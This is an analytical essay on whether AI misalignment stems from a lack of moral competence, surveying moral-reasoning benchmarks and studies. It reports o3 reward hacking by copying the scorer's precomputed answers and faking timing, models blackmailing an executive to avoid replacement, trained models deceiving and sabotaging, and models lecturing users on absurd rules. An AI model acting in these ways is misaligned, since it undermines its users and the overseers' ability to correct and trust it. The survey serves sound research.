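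In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much the tidy cases had helped. They define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but tested reasoning rather than action. They asked six language models and some members of the public to pick out the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Other members of the public then compared the answers in pairs.

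The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, and 590 people judged the answers. Four of the six models did better than the public at picking out the relevant features. No model did worse than the public at any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, so that the reader has to notice which facts matter. A published case might say that a doctor pressured a frightened patient into signing a form. One of these stories might instead give the colour of the form and the time on the ward clock, and say that the patient asked twice whether he could ring his daughter first and that the operating theatre was booked for four.

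This time three of the six models did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, and the other three did about the same. Two also did worse at weighing them. The models and the public did not differ significantly at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weaker models at picking out features, was better than the public at saying what further information it would need.

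The models went only from slightly better than the human answers to slightly worse, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. They turned the judges' choices into a score for each system, with the public's answers at zero. The worst score for picking out features in the second experiment was −0.35, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means a judge would prefer Claude's answer to the public's about 41 percent of the time. The best score in the first experiment was 0.33, for GPT-4o, or about 58 percent.

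Those human answers were also better than typical ones, because several people answered each case and the researchers kept only the best answer. A model that lost to it might still have beaten most of the public. In the second experiment, the researchers also included the best answers from professional moral philosophers, which did no better than the public's on any task. Philosophers may have no special skill at such cases, or the judges may have been unable to recognise that skill, in which case their opinion of Claude's answers is also less reliable.

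Kilov and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2025, so the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The paper remains useful because it shows that the same model can look better or worse than people depending on who picks out the relevant facts.

### Reasons instead of verdicts

If people disagree about the right verdict, a tester can mark the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, does this with 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a weighted checklist of what a good analysis should contain, such as an explicit list of the people affected. The checklists have 23,018 items in total. Another language model checks each answer against every item on its list, and an answer can get full marks whichever side it takes.

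In their final answers, the models that reason before replying met 85.1 percent of the requirements about avoiding harm but only 64.9 percent of those about a clear and logical process. MINT Lab's survey *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a wider gap, 77.5 percent against 41.5 percent, apparently based on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. These scores are consistent with companies training models hard not to give harmful answers. The models may have learned which conclusions are safe without learning to reason their way to them.

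MoReBench also compares its scores with four popular rankings, based respectively on users' preferences, difficult exam questions, competition mathematics and programming. These rankings mostly failed to predict how well a model would do at moral reasoning. Larger models were not reliably better either, and MINT Lab notes that medium-sized ones sometimes beat them. On the face of it, this counts strongly against equal ease, because if moral reasoning came along with general ability, the models that are best at mathematics should also be best at ethics.

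But the comparison covers only strong models. Height matters a great deal in basketball, yet it may predict little among professional players, because they are all tall. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) covers a wider range of models, reporting scores on 100 of the MoReBench dilemmas for three frontier models and four much smaller ones. The frontier models averaged about 70 percent and the small ones about 55. The stronger models were clearly better at moral analysis, even if the benchmark cannot rank the strongest ones.

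Larger models also seem to predict people's preferences better. MINT Lab describes a study in which Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The larger models' choices tended to be closer to people's, but models often exaggerated human preferences. For example, when people moderately favoured one option, GPT-4 chose it almost every time. A model can do well on such a test by knowing what people would choose, even if it cannot explain why those choices would be right.

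Zhu and Lazar's main complaint is that MoReBench gives people and models different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics, while the models wrote essays, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too, and checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics these contained:

| Models | Share of the philosophers' points in the models' rubrics | Score for the models' essays |
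|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four small models | 81–86% | 54–58% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that each item should be general enough for different good answers to satisfy it. When they rewrote the rubrics to comply, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

The rewriting is a strong criticism of the benchmark, but the rubric-writing result is weaker evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. Another explanation is that long lists match many of the philosophers' points, and that points such as "considers everyone affected" fit almost any dilemma. The 89 percent figure would also be easier to interpret if we knew how much of one philosopher's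 rubric a second philosopher would reproduce.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side made. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, 5,748 points came only from the models and 2,542 only from the philosophers. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had by far the best ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points. More points are not always better, since a trainee who can list forty things that bear on a patient's consent may still not see which of them matters in the case at hand. In Hills's terms, the rubrics are evidence that models can supply reasons. The essays, where the small models fall well behind, are closer to a test of whether a model can use those reasons to reach a judgement.

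Seth Lazar co-wrote the optimistic paper and both the sceptical ones by Kilov and Snoswell, so this disagreement is not between rival camps. His overall view, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median person. He distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his group has mostly studied the first.

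He also reports that after models learn to obey the rules that apply to them, they become far too insistent that users obey rules, even absurd or unjust ones. A rubric might miss this weakness, which would make a model a poor guide when the accepted rule is wrong. For example, a medical student who wanted to avoid practising examinations on unconscious patients might get a lecture on hospital policy.

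### The same dilemma in different words

A system that responds to the morally relevant features of a case should give the same verdict when only the irrelevant ones change. Models often fail this test. Oh and Demberg found in 2025 that relabeling or reordering the options can change models' verdicts on moral dilemmas. Haas and colleagues mention research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a short reply or offered multiple choice.

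These failures might only be quirks of questionnaires, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first. In September 2026, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reported a test in which models had to act. They put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated jobs:

- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but waiting may allow a spill.
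- A technical-support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, who has already refused one because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company may tell a customer how it uses his data, but its instructions encourage it to send him a link to the privacy policy instead.

Both choices are defensible in each job. Libert and colleagues wrote every dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times on each model. They use "moral competence" in a thinner sense than Haas and colleagues do, for a pattern of behaviour that any coherent moral outlook would require. It has four conditions:

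1. Verdict stability requires that the choice does not depend on wording, punctuation or the names of the agent's tools.
2. Monotonicity requires that as the stakes rise along one scale, the model either keeps its verdict or moves in one direction, without going back and forth.
3. Decisiveness requires that a model facing the same version again and again mostly does the same thing.
4. Pareto viability requires that when everyone affected prefers one option, and everyone in authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

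The elderly customer shows how monotonicity works. The price of the upgrade rises in five steps, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. A model may recommend the upgrade at every price, or at none, or stop at some point. It should not stop and then start again when the price becomes ruinous. Suppose it recommends the upgrade in 90, 70, 40, 10 and then 30 percent of runs. From step to step, the rate moves by 20, 30, 30 and 20 points, or 100 in total, but from first to last it has moved only 60. The score is the second figure divided by the first:

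60 ÷ 100 = 0.6

If the last rate had been 5 percent instead of 30, both figures would have been 85 and the score would have been 1. Libert and colleagues also correct for small changes due to chance.

Most models did well on this condition, and only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4, however, recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth.

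Stability was much worse. For eight of the nine models, changing only the wording moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another at the same level of seriousness.

Six of the nine models were also indecisive about the privacy question. They scored below 0.2 for decisiveness, on a scale from 0 (splitting evenly between the options) to 1 (always making the same choice). A score below 0.2 corresponds roughly to making the less common choice in more than a quarter of runs.

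Some models failed even when the right choice was clear. In one version of the privacy job, the legal team reports that the internal documents contain errors, and the customer says he would rather read the policy online. Claude still gave him the details from the documents. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in all of these clear cases but was inconsistent when the same job was ambiguous.

Libert and colleagues combine the four scores so that a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. The highest average was 0.75, for Kimi K2.6, and the lowest was 0.53, for GPT-5.4. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on privacy.

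One study suggests, based on three scripted dilemmas, that agents based on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Three dilemmas cannot support so sweeping a conclusion. When two options are almost equally good, a slight change in wording may be enough to change the choice, and a sensible person might also go either way. It would be more worrying if wording had the same effect where one option is plainly wrong.

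Rewording a scenario sometimes changes what a model does. Libert and colleagues also reworded a published scenario in which an AI trader can act on an illegal tip. Llama 3.3 70B never acted on the tip with some company names, but did so in 88.7 percent of runs with others. Three other models refused in all 27,000 trials. They may have a stable objection to insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a famous test, and the results don't establish which. The main experiment used new dilemmas because of this same imitation problem.

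The four conditions are a minimum, and a model could pass all of them without being good. On privacy, Claude nearly always disclosed the details and Kimi usually withheld them, yet they got almost the same score. Bruno, the AIXI agent that earns reward when patients die, could be perfectly stable and decisive, and could do as everyone wished whenever somebody was watching. But failing the conditions badly is evidence that something other than the moral features of the case determines the verdict.

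### Whether people do any better

Two months earlier, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) claimed in *Artificial Persons* that models are more consistent across framings than typical people are, which seems hard to reconcile with a shift of 99 points. They do not infer that models are already persons, and they deny that current systems have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life, which the philosopher John Rawls required of persons.

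The two claims are compatible because only one of them is about people. Libert and colleagues measured each model against a standard of coherence and tested no people, so a model could fall far short of that standard and still be more consistent than an ordinary person. The 99-point shift is also the largest for any model at any level of any job, whereas a claim about typical consistency concerns the average. A model may also be less consistent when it acts as an agent that must decide whether to press a button than when it gives its opinion in a conversation.

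The other studies also differ in what they compare models with:

| Study | What it compares the models with |
|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues | An expert's published advice, as ordinary people judge it |
| Kilov and colleagues | The best of several answers from the public and, in the second experiment, from philosophers |
| *MoReBench* | Rubrics that philosophers wrote |
| Zhu and Lazar | The same rubrics, treated as the philosophers' attempt at a shared task |
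| Oh and Demberg | The same model's verdicts under other labels and orders |
| Libert and colleagues | The same model's choices under other wordings and stakes |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | The consistency of typical people |

Wording also affects people's choices. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. This 50-point shift is large but smaller than the worst shift for eight of the nine models.

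Such figures are not quite comparable, though, because different people saw each version of the disease problem, so the experiment does not show how consistent any one person was. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors would always disclose a certain fact to a patient and the other half never would. As a group they would score 0 for decisiveness, although each doctor is completely decisive. A model that discloses the fact in half of its runs gets the same score because a single system keeps changing its choice. A fair test would give the same people several wordings, with enough time between them to forget their earlier answers.

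According to MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires, one about abstract moral values and one about concrete acts. The models were about as consistent as people within each questionnaire, but less consistent between the two. Their abstract values accounted for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their concrete judgements, against 17 to 38 percent for people. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The result still shows that a model can answer consistently within one kind of question without applying its stated values to another, so a claim that models are more consistent than people has to specify the kind of consistency.

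The right comparison also depends on what one wants to know. A hospital choosing between a model and an overworked doctor should ask which does better, and that may be the model. But the fact that people are easily swayed too doesn't settle whether the model responds to moral considerations. It would show only that people are less competent than they think. A flaw in a widely used model also affects everyone whose wording triggers it, whereas a doctor's quirks affect only her own patients.

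### The comparison with mathematics

Language models have improved greatly at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). A program can check the answer to each of these problems.

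No test of moral reasoning shows a rise like this, which fits the view that models learn ethics less readily. But the tests are too unreliable to show how much less. If rewriting the rubrics can add 18 points to the models' scores, a model that improved by 10 points might have become better at ethics or just better at satisfying rubrics. Nobody knows what a perfect score for moral reasoning would mean either. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a post introducing the benchmark, contrasts it with tests in fields that have objectively correct answers.

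The lack of checkable answers makes moral reasoning harder to train as well as to test, and Snoswell and colleagues propose a partial substitute. Researchers would collect examples of good moral reasoning under several different theories, train a model to recognise it, and use that model to reward other models during training. This could well make models argue more carefully and consistently. It would be less useful for finding errors that the people who chose the examples had also made.

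## Whether misaligned systems fail for lack of moral competence

OpenAI's boat-racing program had no representation of right or wrong, or even of a race. Some people conclude that such programs fail because they have no moral sense, so their failures are weak evidence of how a mind with one would behave. This would fit Deutsch's view that AI is the opposite of AGI. If it is true, the remedy for misalignment is to build machines that understand more about ethics.

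Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, argues for something like this remedy, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". A pocket calculator does arithmetic very well without understanding it. Iashvili thinks language models are much the same with morality, and that they are hard to align because they don't understand what alignment means. Companies control them with filters and human ratings, which he calls censorship. If a man asks how to break into his own locked car because his dog is overheating inside, a model may tell him that breaking into cars is illegal. Someone with worse intentions can get round the rule by disguising his request, because the model doesn't understand what the rule is for. Iashvili thinks a machine that understood the reasons would have to argue with itself before doing harm, which would at least give people time to switch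 it off.

Iashvili says he would prefer a self-doubting "Hamlet-AI" to an efficient "Eichmann-AI". But Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, was a human being who could comprehend what he was doing. At his trial he even gave a roughly correct account of Kant's central moral principle. Iashvili accepts that people who comprehend still misbehave, and that machines would too. He also wants empathy built into the machine's purpose. Empathy of this kind is a concern for others, so if the machine behaved well, the reason might be that concern rather than its comprehension.

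Wallach and Vallor (2020) argue in *Moral machines* that the usual vocabulary of alignment, such as utility functions and preferences, has no ethical significance in itself, and that people can be sure that human-level AI is safe only if it embodies something like virtue. Dung suggests that on one reading they confuse moral abilities with goals, though he says that more charitable readings are also plausible. One such reading is that virtue includes both, since an honest person can recognise a misleading statement and is also reluctant to make one. But engineers still need to know whether a machine that lacks virtue is missing the abilities or the goals.

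*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) concludes that the alignment problem would probably persist even if machines were governed by the same moral standards as people. Human experience supports this, since companies hire people who live by those standards and still need auditors.

### Three diagnoses of the same failure

Imagine that a hospital uses a program to book operations and rewards it for the number carried out each week. The program may book an operation only if the patient's record shows consent, and it starts ticking the consent box itself. Patients arrive for operations that nobody has explained to them. The program might be doing this for any of these reasons:

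1. It has no moral concepts, and the box is only a switch that lets bookings go through.
2. It has moral concepts but judges wrongly, because it thinks that anyone who comes to the clinic has agreed to an operation.
3. It judges correctly that it is forging consent, and does so anyway.

The booking records would look the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, investigators could ask the program about similar acts by other people, and then explain to it what is wrong with ticking the box:

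| Diagnosis | Its verdicts on other people's acts | What it does after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It has no moral concepts | It cannot tell real consent from forged consent in unfamiliar cases | It carries on until someone changes the rule or the reward |
| It judges wrongly | It gets most cases right but approves of this one | It changes its verdict and stops |
| It judges correctly and acts otherwise | It condemns this case too | It agrees and carries on |

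The questions should use unfamiliar wording, and the answers should have no consequences for the program, since a program that gains by looking innocent might lie. The results could still mislead. A tired doctor may know that a patient has to agree to a procedure but not think of it. Reminding her before she acts would show whether forgetting was the problem, because she would stop if it was.

People can also mistake a wrong goal for a lack of ability. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming. But if all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, it may have learned to shoot people in hats. One reader objected that if every departure from what people want counts as misalignment, ordinary buggy software does too. That is a fair complaint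 about the word, but engineers still need to know which fault the drone has, because better aim would make it safer in the first case and more deadly in the second.

The same applies to moral knowledge. Teaching the booking program more about consent would help if it had misunderstood what consent is. If it was knowingly forging consent, the lessons might only make it harder to catch, as they would with Bruno.

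### The boat that circled

The boat program had no moral concepts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people intended it to play, so it could not have known that it was reward hacking.

But the boat circled because its training made it more likely to repeat whatever had raised its score, not because it lacked moral concepts. Circling in a video game is not immoral, and the same training would still have favoured it if the designers had added a complete knowledge of ethics but left the scoring unchanged.

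The designers could have got the boat round the course without teaching it any ethics. DeepMind notes that rewards for intermediate steps can change the best strategy if they are not "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, designers give every position on the course a value, and the boat earns the change in value as it moves. Say the start is worth 0, the lagoon 30 and the finish 100. A boat that goes from the start to the lagoon earns 30, and it loses 30 if it goes back. However many loops it makes, each one earns nothing:

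30 − 30 = 0

Reaching the finish earns a reward of 100, whatever the route. A boat with these rewards would gain nothing by circling, but it would understand racing no better than before.

OpenAI's suggestions were also ways of improving the target. Its researchers proposed letting the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its performance, or working out a sensible reward from many similar games. They warned that the last method could go wrong too, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for driving off the road might give little weight to avoiding it in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

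So the boat's failure is weak evidence about how a mind with moral concepts would behave, but that is no reason to think moral concepts would have prevented the failure.

### Adding an artificial conscience

Researchers have tried giving simple agents the moral knowledge they lack. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Annotators spent six months reading the games' source code, marking good and bad acts and grading each from 1 to 3. The games' points were a poor guide to morality, since 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points for human experts were immoral.

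The agent in this experiment learned to estimate how many points each command would eventually bring. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a separate language model trained to recognise immoral acts from short descriptions. When this model flagged a command as immoral, they subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate. If the agent estimated 6 points for stealing a lamp and 2 for leaving it, the estimate for stealing would fall to −4, and the agent would leave the lamp.

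In some runs Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the language model with the annotators' own verdicts, which were by definition correct. In others they gave the verdicts a weaker effect, taking 0.5 off the reward for an immoral act and leaving the agent to learn from the loss. The immorality score adds up the grades of the harmful acts in one play of a game:

| Source of moral verdicts | Effect of a bad verdict | Immorality score | Share of the game completed |
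|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language model | 0.5 off the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Language model | 10 off the estimate | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | 0.5 off the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | 10 off the estimate | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Better judgement led to better conduct, and the language model had plenty of room for improvement, since it got only 63.4 percent of a hard set of moral questions right. But even when the agent was given the annotators' verdicts, it behaved nearly ten times worse if those verdicts had only a weak effect. Part of the difference may have arisen because the agent had to learn from the lost reward by trial and error, whereas the subtraction worked immediately. Either way, the effect of the moral knowledge depended heavily on how the designers connected it to the agent's choices.

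The conscience barely reduced the agent's progress, which is less impressive given that none of these agents got through even 4 percent of a game on average. The human experts finished every game, and their immorality score was 14.12.

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, labeled for wrongs such as deception, theft and killing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues tested agents on ten of the games and scored their ethical violations on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100. An agent trained only to win points scored 162 for violations and won 29.7 percent of the available points. Training with an artificial conscience lowered its violation score to 106, and it still won 27.7 percent of the points.

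Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and consults moral classifiers each time it chooses. If *α* is the weight given to the classifiers, the probability of an action is:

(1 − *α*) × the agent's probability + *α* × the classifiers' probability

Suppose the agent would lie with probability 0.8 and the classifiers give that action a probability of 0.1. Giving the two probabilities equal weight means the agent lies with probability 0.45. In the games, equal weights reduced violations to 100 and points to 15.6 percent. When the classifiers had complete control, violations fell to 95, but the agent won only 11.9 percent of the points, about as many as it would have won at random.

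Mujtaba and colleagues then ran the method in reverse. A designer enters 0 for deception to reduce it, or 1 to increase it. The classifier stays the same, but its output counts with the opposite sign. When they tried this on agents trained with a conscience, deception and killing rose almost to the level of the agent trained only to win points. A classifier that can recognise killing is therefore as useful for seeking it out as for avoiding it.

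These small game-playing agents belong to an earlier stage of AI, but they show the distinction unusually clearly because one part of the system detects wrongs and a separate setting determines how it responds. Nobody can separate the two as cleanly in a large language model.

Engineers can instead train a language model to reason from principles before it acts. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 this way, using written principles that included one against covert actions. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. This is the result Iashvili would hope for. But the trained model's output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement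 may therefore disappear when that awareness is absent.

### Models that admit they are cheating

Modern language models can explain what their users want, which the boat could not do. METR gave o3 and other models tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and a scorer would check the program's output against the correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it instead of doing the calculation. The program also interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

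METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, and on one task in that set o3 reward hacked at some point in every run. The second set's tasks were harder and let the model see exactly how the scorer worked, which may have suggested the idea. METR's methods missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR tried adding different instructions, with 20 runs for each. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when told that its work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thinks the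 model could probably tell that this was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a small replication with similar results. Of the five models compared, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being explicitly told not to.

METR concludes that these models understand what users want but do not share their goals. The reminders failed, which supports this conclusion because it suggests that o3 had not just forgotten that cheating was unwelcome. On some tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its hack was what the user wanted, so it seems to have misjudged what the user wanted there. The ten "no" answers and the failed reminders also come from different tasks, so neither task provides both pieces of evidence.

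METR's question was also about the user's intention, not about right and wrong. Someone playing chess against his boss may know that she would like him to lose, and see nothing wrong with winning. METR suggests that models may similarly treat some tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can knowingly act against its user's intention, but weaker evidence that it can knowingly do wrong.

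METR's explanation of why models cheat resembles the explanation for the boat. Training rewards high scores, cheating is often an effective way to get them, and the tests probably resemble the training. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR thinks it may be better to use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and close them.

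In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies, comes closer to testing moral judgement. Each model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the company's emails that the company was taking a more global view, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that shared this view, and that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers made blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement by including emails that suggested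 colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind and nobody could reach the board in time.

Nine of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least 79 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 96 percent. GPT-4o did it in 15 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in none, although a small change to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12 percent. In other versions of the scenario, either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. None of the models misbehaved when the researchers removed both.

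Some models remarked on the ethics of what they were about to do. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* quotes Grok 3 Beta's reasoning. Grok called using the affair "risky and unethical", but concluded that it might be the most effective way to get a delay. Unlike o3's answers to METR, this is a moral verdict, and Grok gave it before acting and without being asked whether blackmail was wrong.

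Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the large differences in blackmail rates between models. There is no reason to think that Claude Opus 4 knew less about why blackmail is wrong than GPT-4o did. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model had scruples, since it may not have noticed that it could use the affair for blackmail.

The scenario is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary work, because Anthropic deliberately closed off the decent options. It found that models generally preferred those options when they were available, and when it published the study, it knew of no such blackmail in real use. Still, the study shows that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still do harm that nobody requested.

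### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to do one bad thing can affect the rest of its behaviour. *Nature* published the work the following year. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security flaws, without warning the user. If language models had no concept of wrongdoing, this training should have had little effect on their other behaviour.

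The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice on topics unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned in ways like these, while the original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code to use in a class on computer security. This model wrote the same kind of code but did not become misaligned in other ways. So the broader misalignment came from what the code implied about the assistant's attitude to the user, rather than from the code itself.

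In later experiments, researchers found that cheating can spread in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on trivial examples of reward hacking, and the models then hacked rewards in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning. Under some conditions, these models also deceived people, sabotaged work and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

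The training data on insecure code included nothing about enslaving people, so something already in the model must have connected the two. The most likely link is a general notion of malicious behaviour that the model had learned from human writing. This notion may be only a grasp of what people condemn, but Iashvili's calculator has nothing like it. The notion also seems to have made the model's behaviour worse in this experiment, because without it the training might have taught the model only to write insecure code.

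One could test whether training of this kind also changes a model's judgements by asking the retrained model to assess what other people have done. If it still condemned deception in others while deceiving its own users, the training would have changed its conduct but left its knowledge intact. If it began to approve of deception generally, it would be closer to a system that judges wrongly.

### Whether the models were only imitating

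When Grok called blackmail unethical, it may have been imitating people rather than judging. Characters in novels often say they know they shouldn't do something just before they do it, and a model trained on novels could reproduce that pattern. Changing the wording of a dilemma can also reverse a model's verdict, so a single remark is poor evidence of a settled judgement.

But if the remark was imitation, the blackmail may have been too. An affair, a deadline and an unreachable board are typical elements of a thriller, and the model may simply have continued the story. On this interpretation, it had neither a conscience to overrule nor a goal to pursue. This would matter for diagnosing the failure, but a real person in Kyle's position would still receive the same email.

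Anthropic has some evidence against the idea that the models were only playing a part. When it told Claude to work out whether it was in a test before acting, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. That is not what one would expect if Claude blackmailed people only because it thought they were fictional. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude might also have been playing a part when it said the situation was real.

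The theory that misalignment comes from a lack of moral competence is untestable if bad behaviour is enough to prove that a machine didn't understand ethics. The claim that every wrongdoer lacks knowledge is untestable for the same reason. Such a theory would also give engineers no way to check a machine's understanding before giving it access to a company's email. This problem matters for anyone who uses the imitation objection to argue that the models never really judged blackmail to be wrong, and so perhaps blackmailed Kyle because they didn't understand ethics. It also matters for strong internalists, who could argue much the same.

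To avoid this, researchers would need to test a model's understanding separately from its conduct. Hills's list of abilities would be a reasonable place to start. They could give a model unfamiliar cases of pressure and secrecy, some blackmail and others only resembling it, and check whether it gives the right verdicts for the right reasons and whether its verdicts stay the same when the cases are reworded. They would then put the same model in Alex's role. If it passed the first test and still blackmailed Kyle, a lack of understanding would be a poor explanation. If models that did better on the first test were consistently less likely to blackmail him, Iashvili's remedy would have some support.
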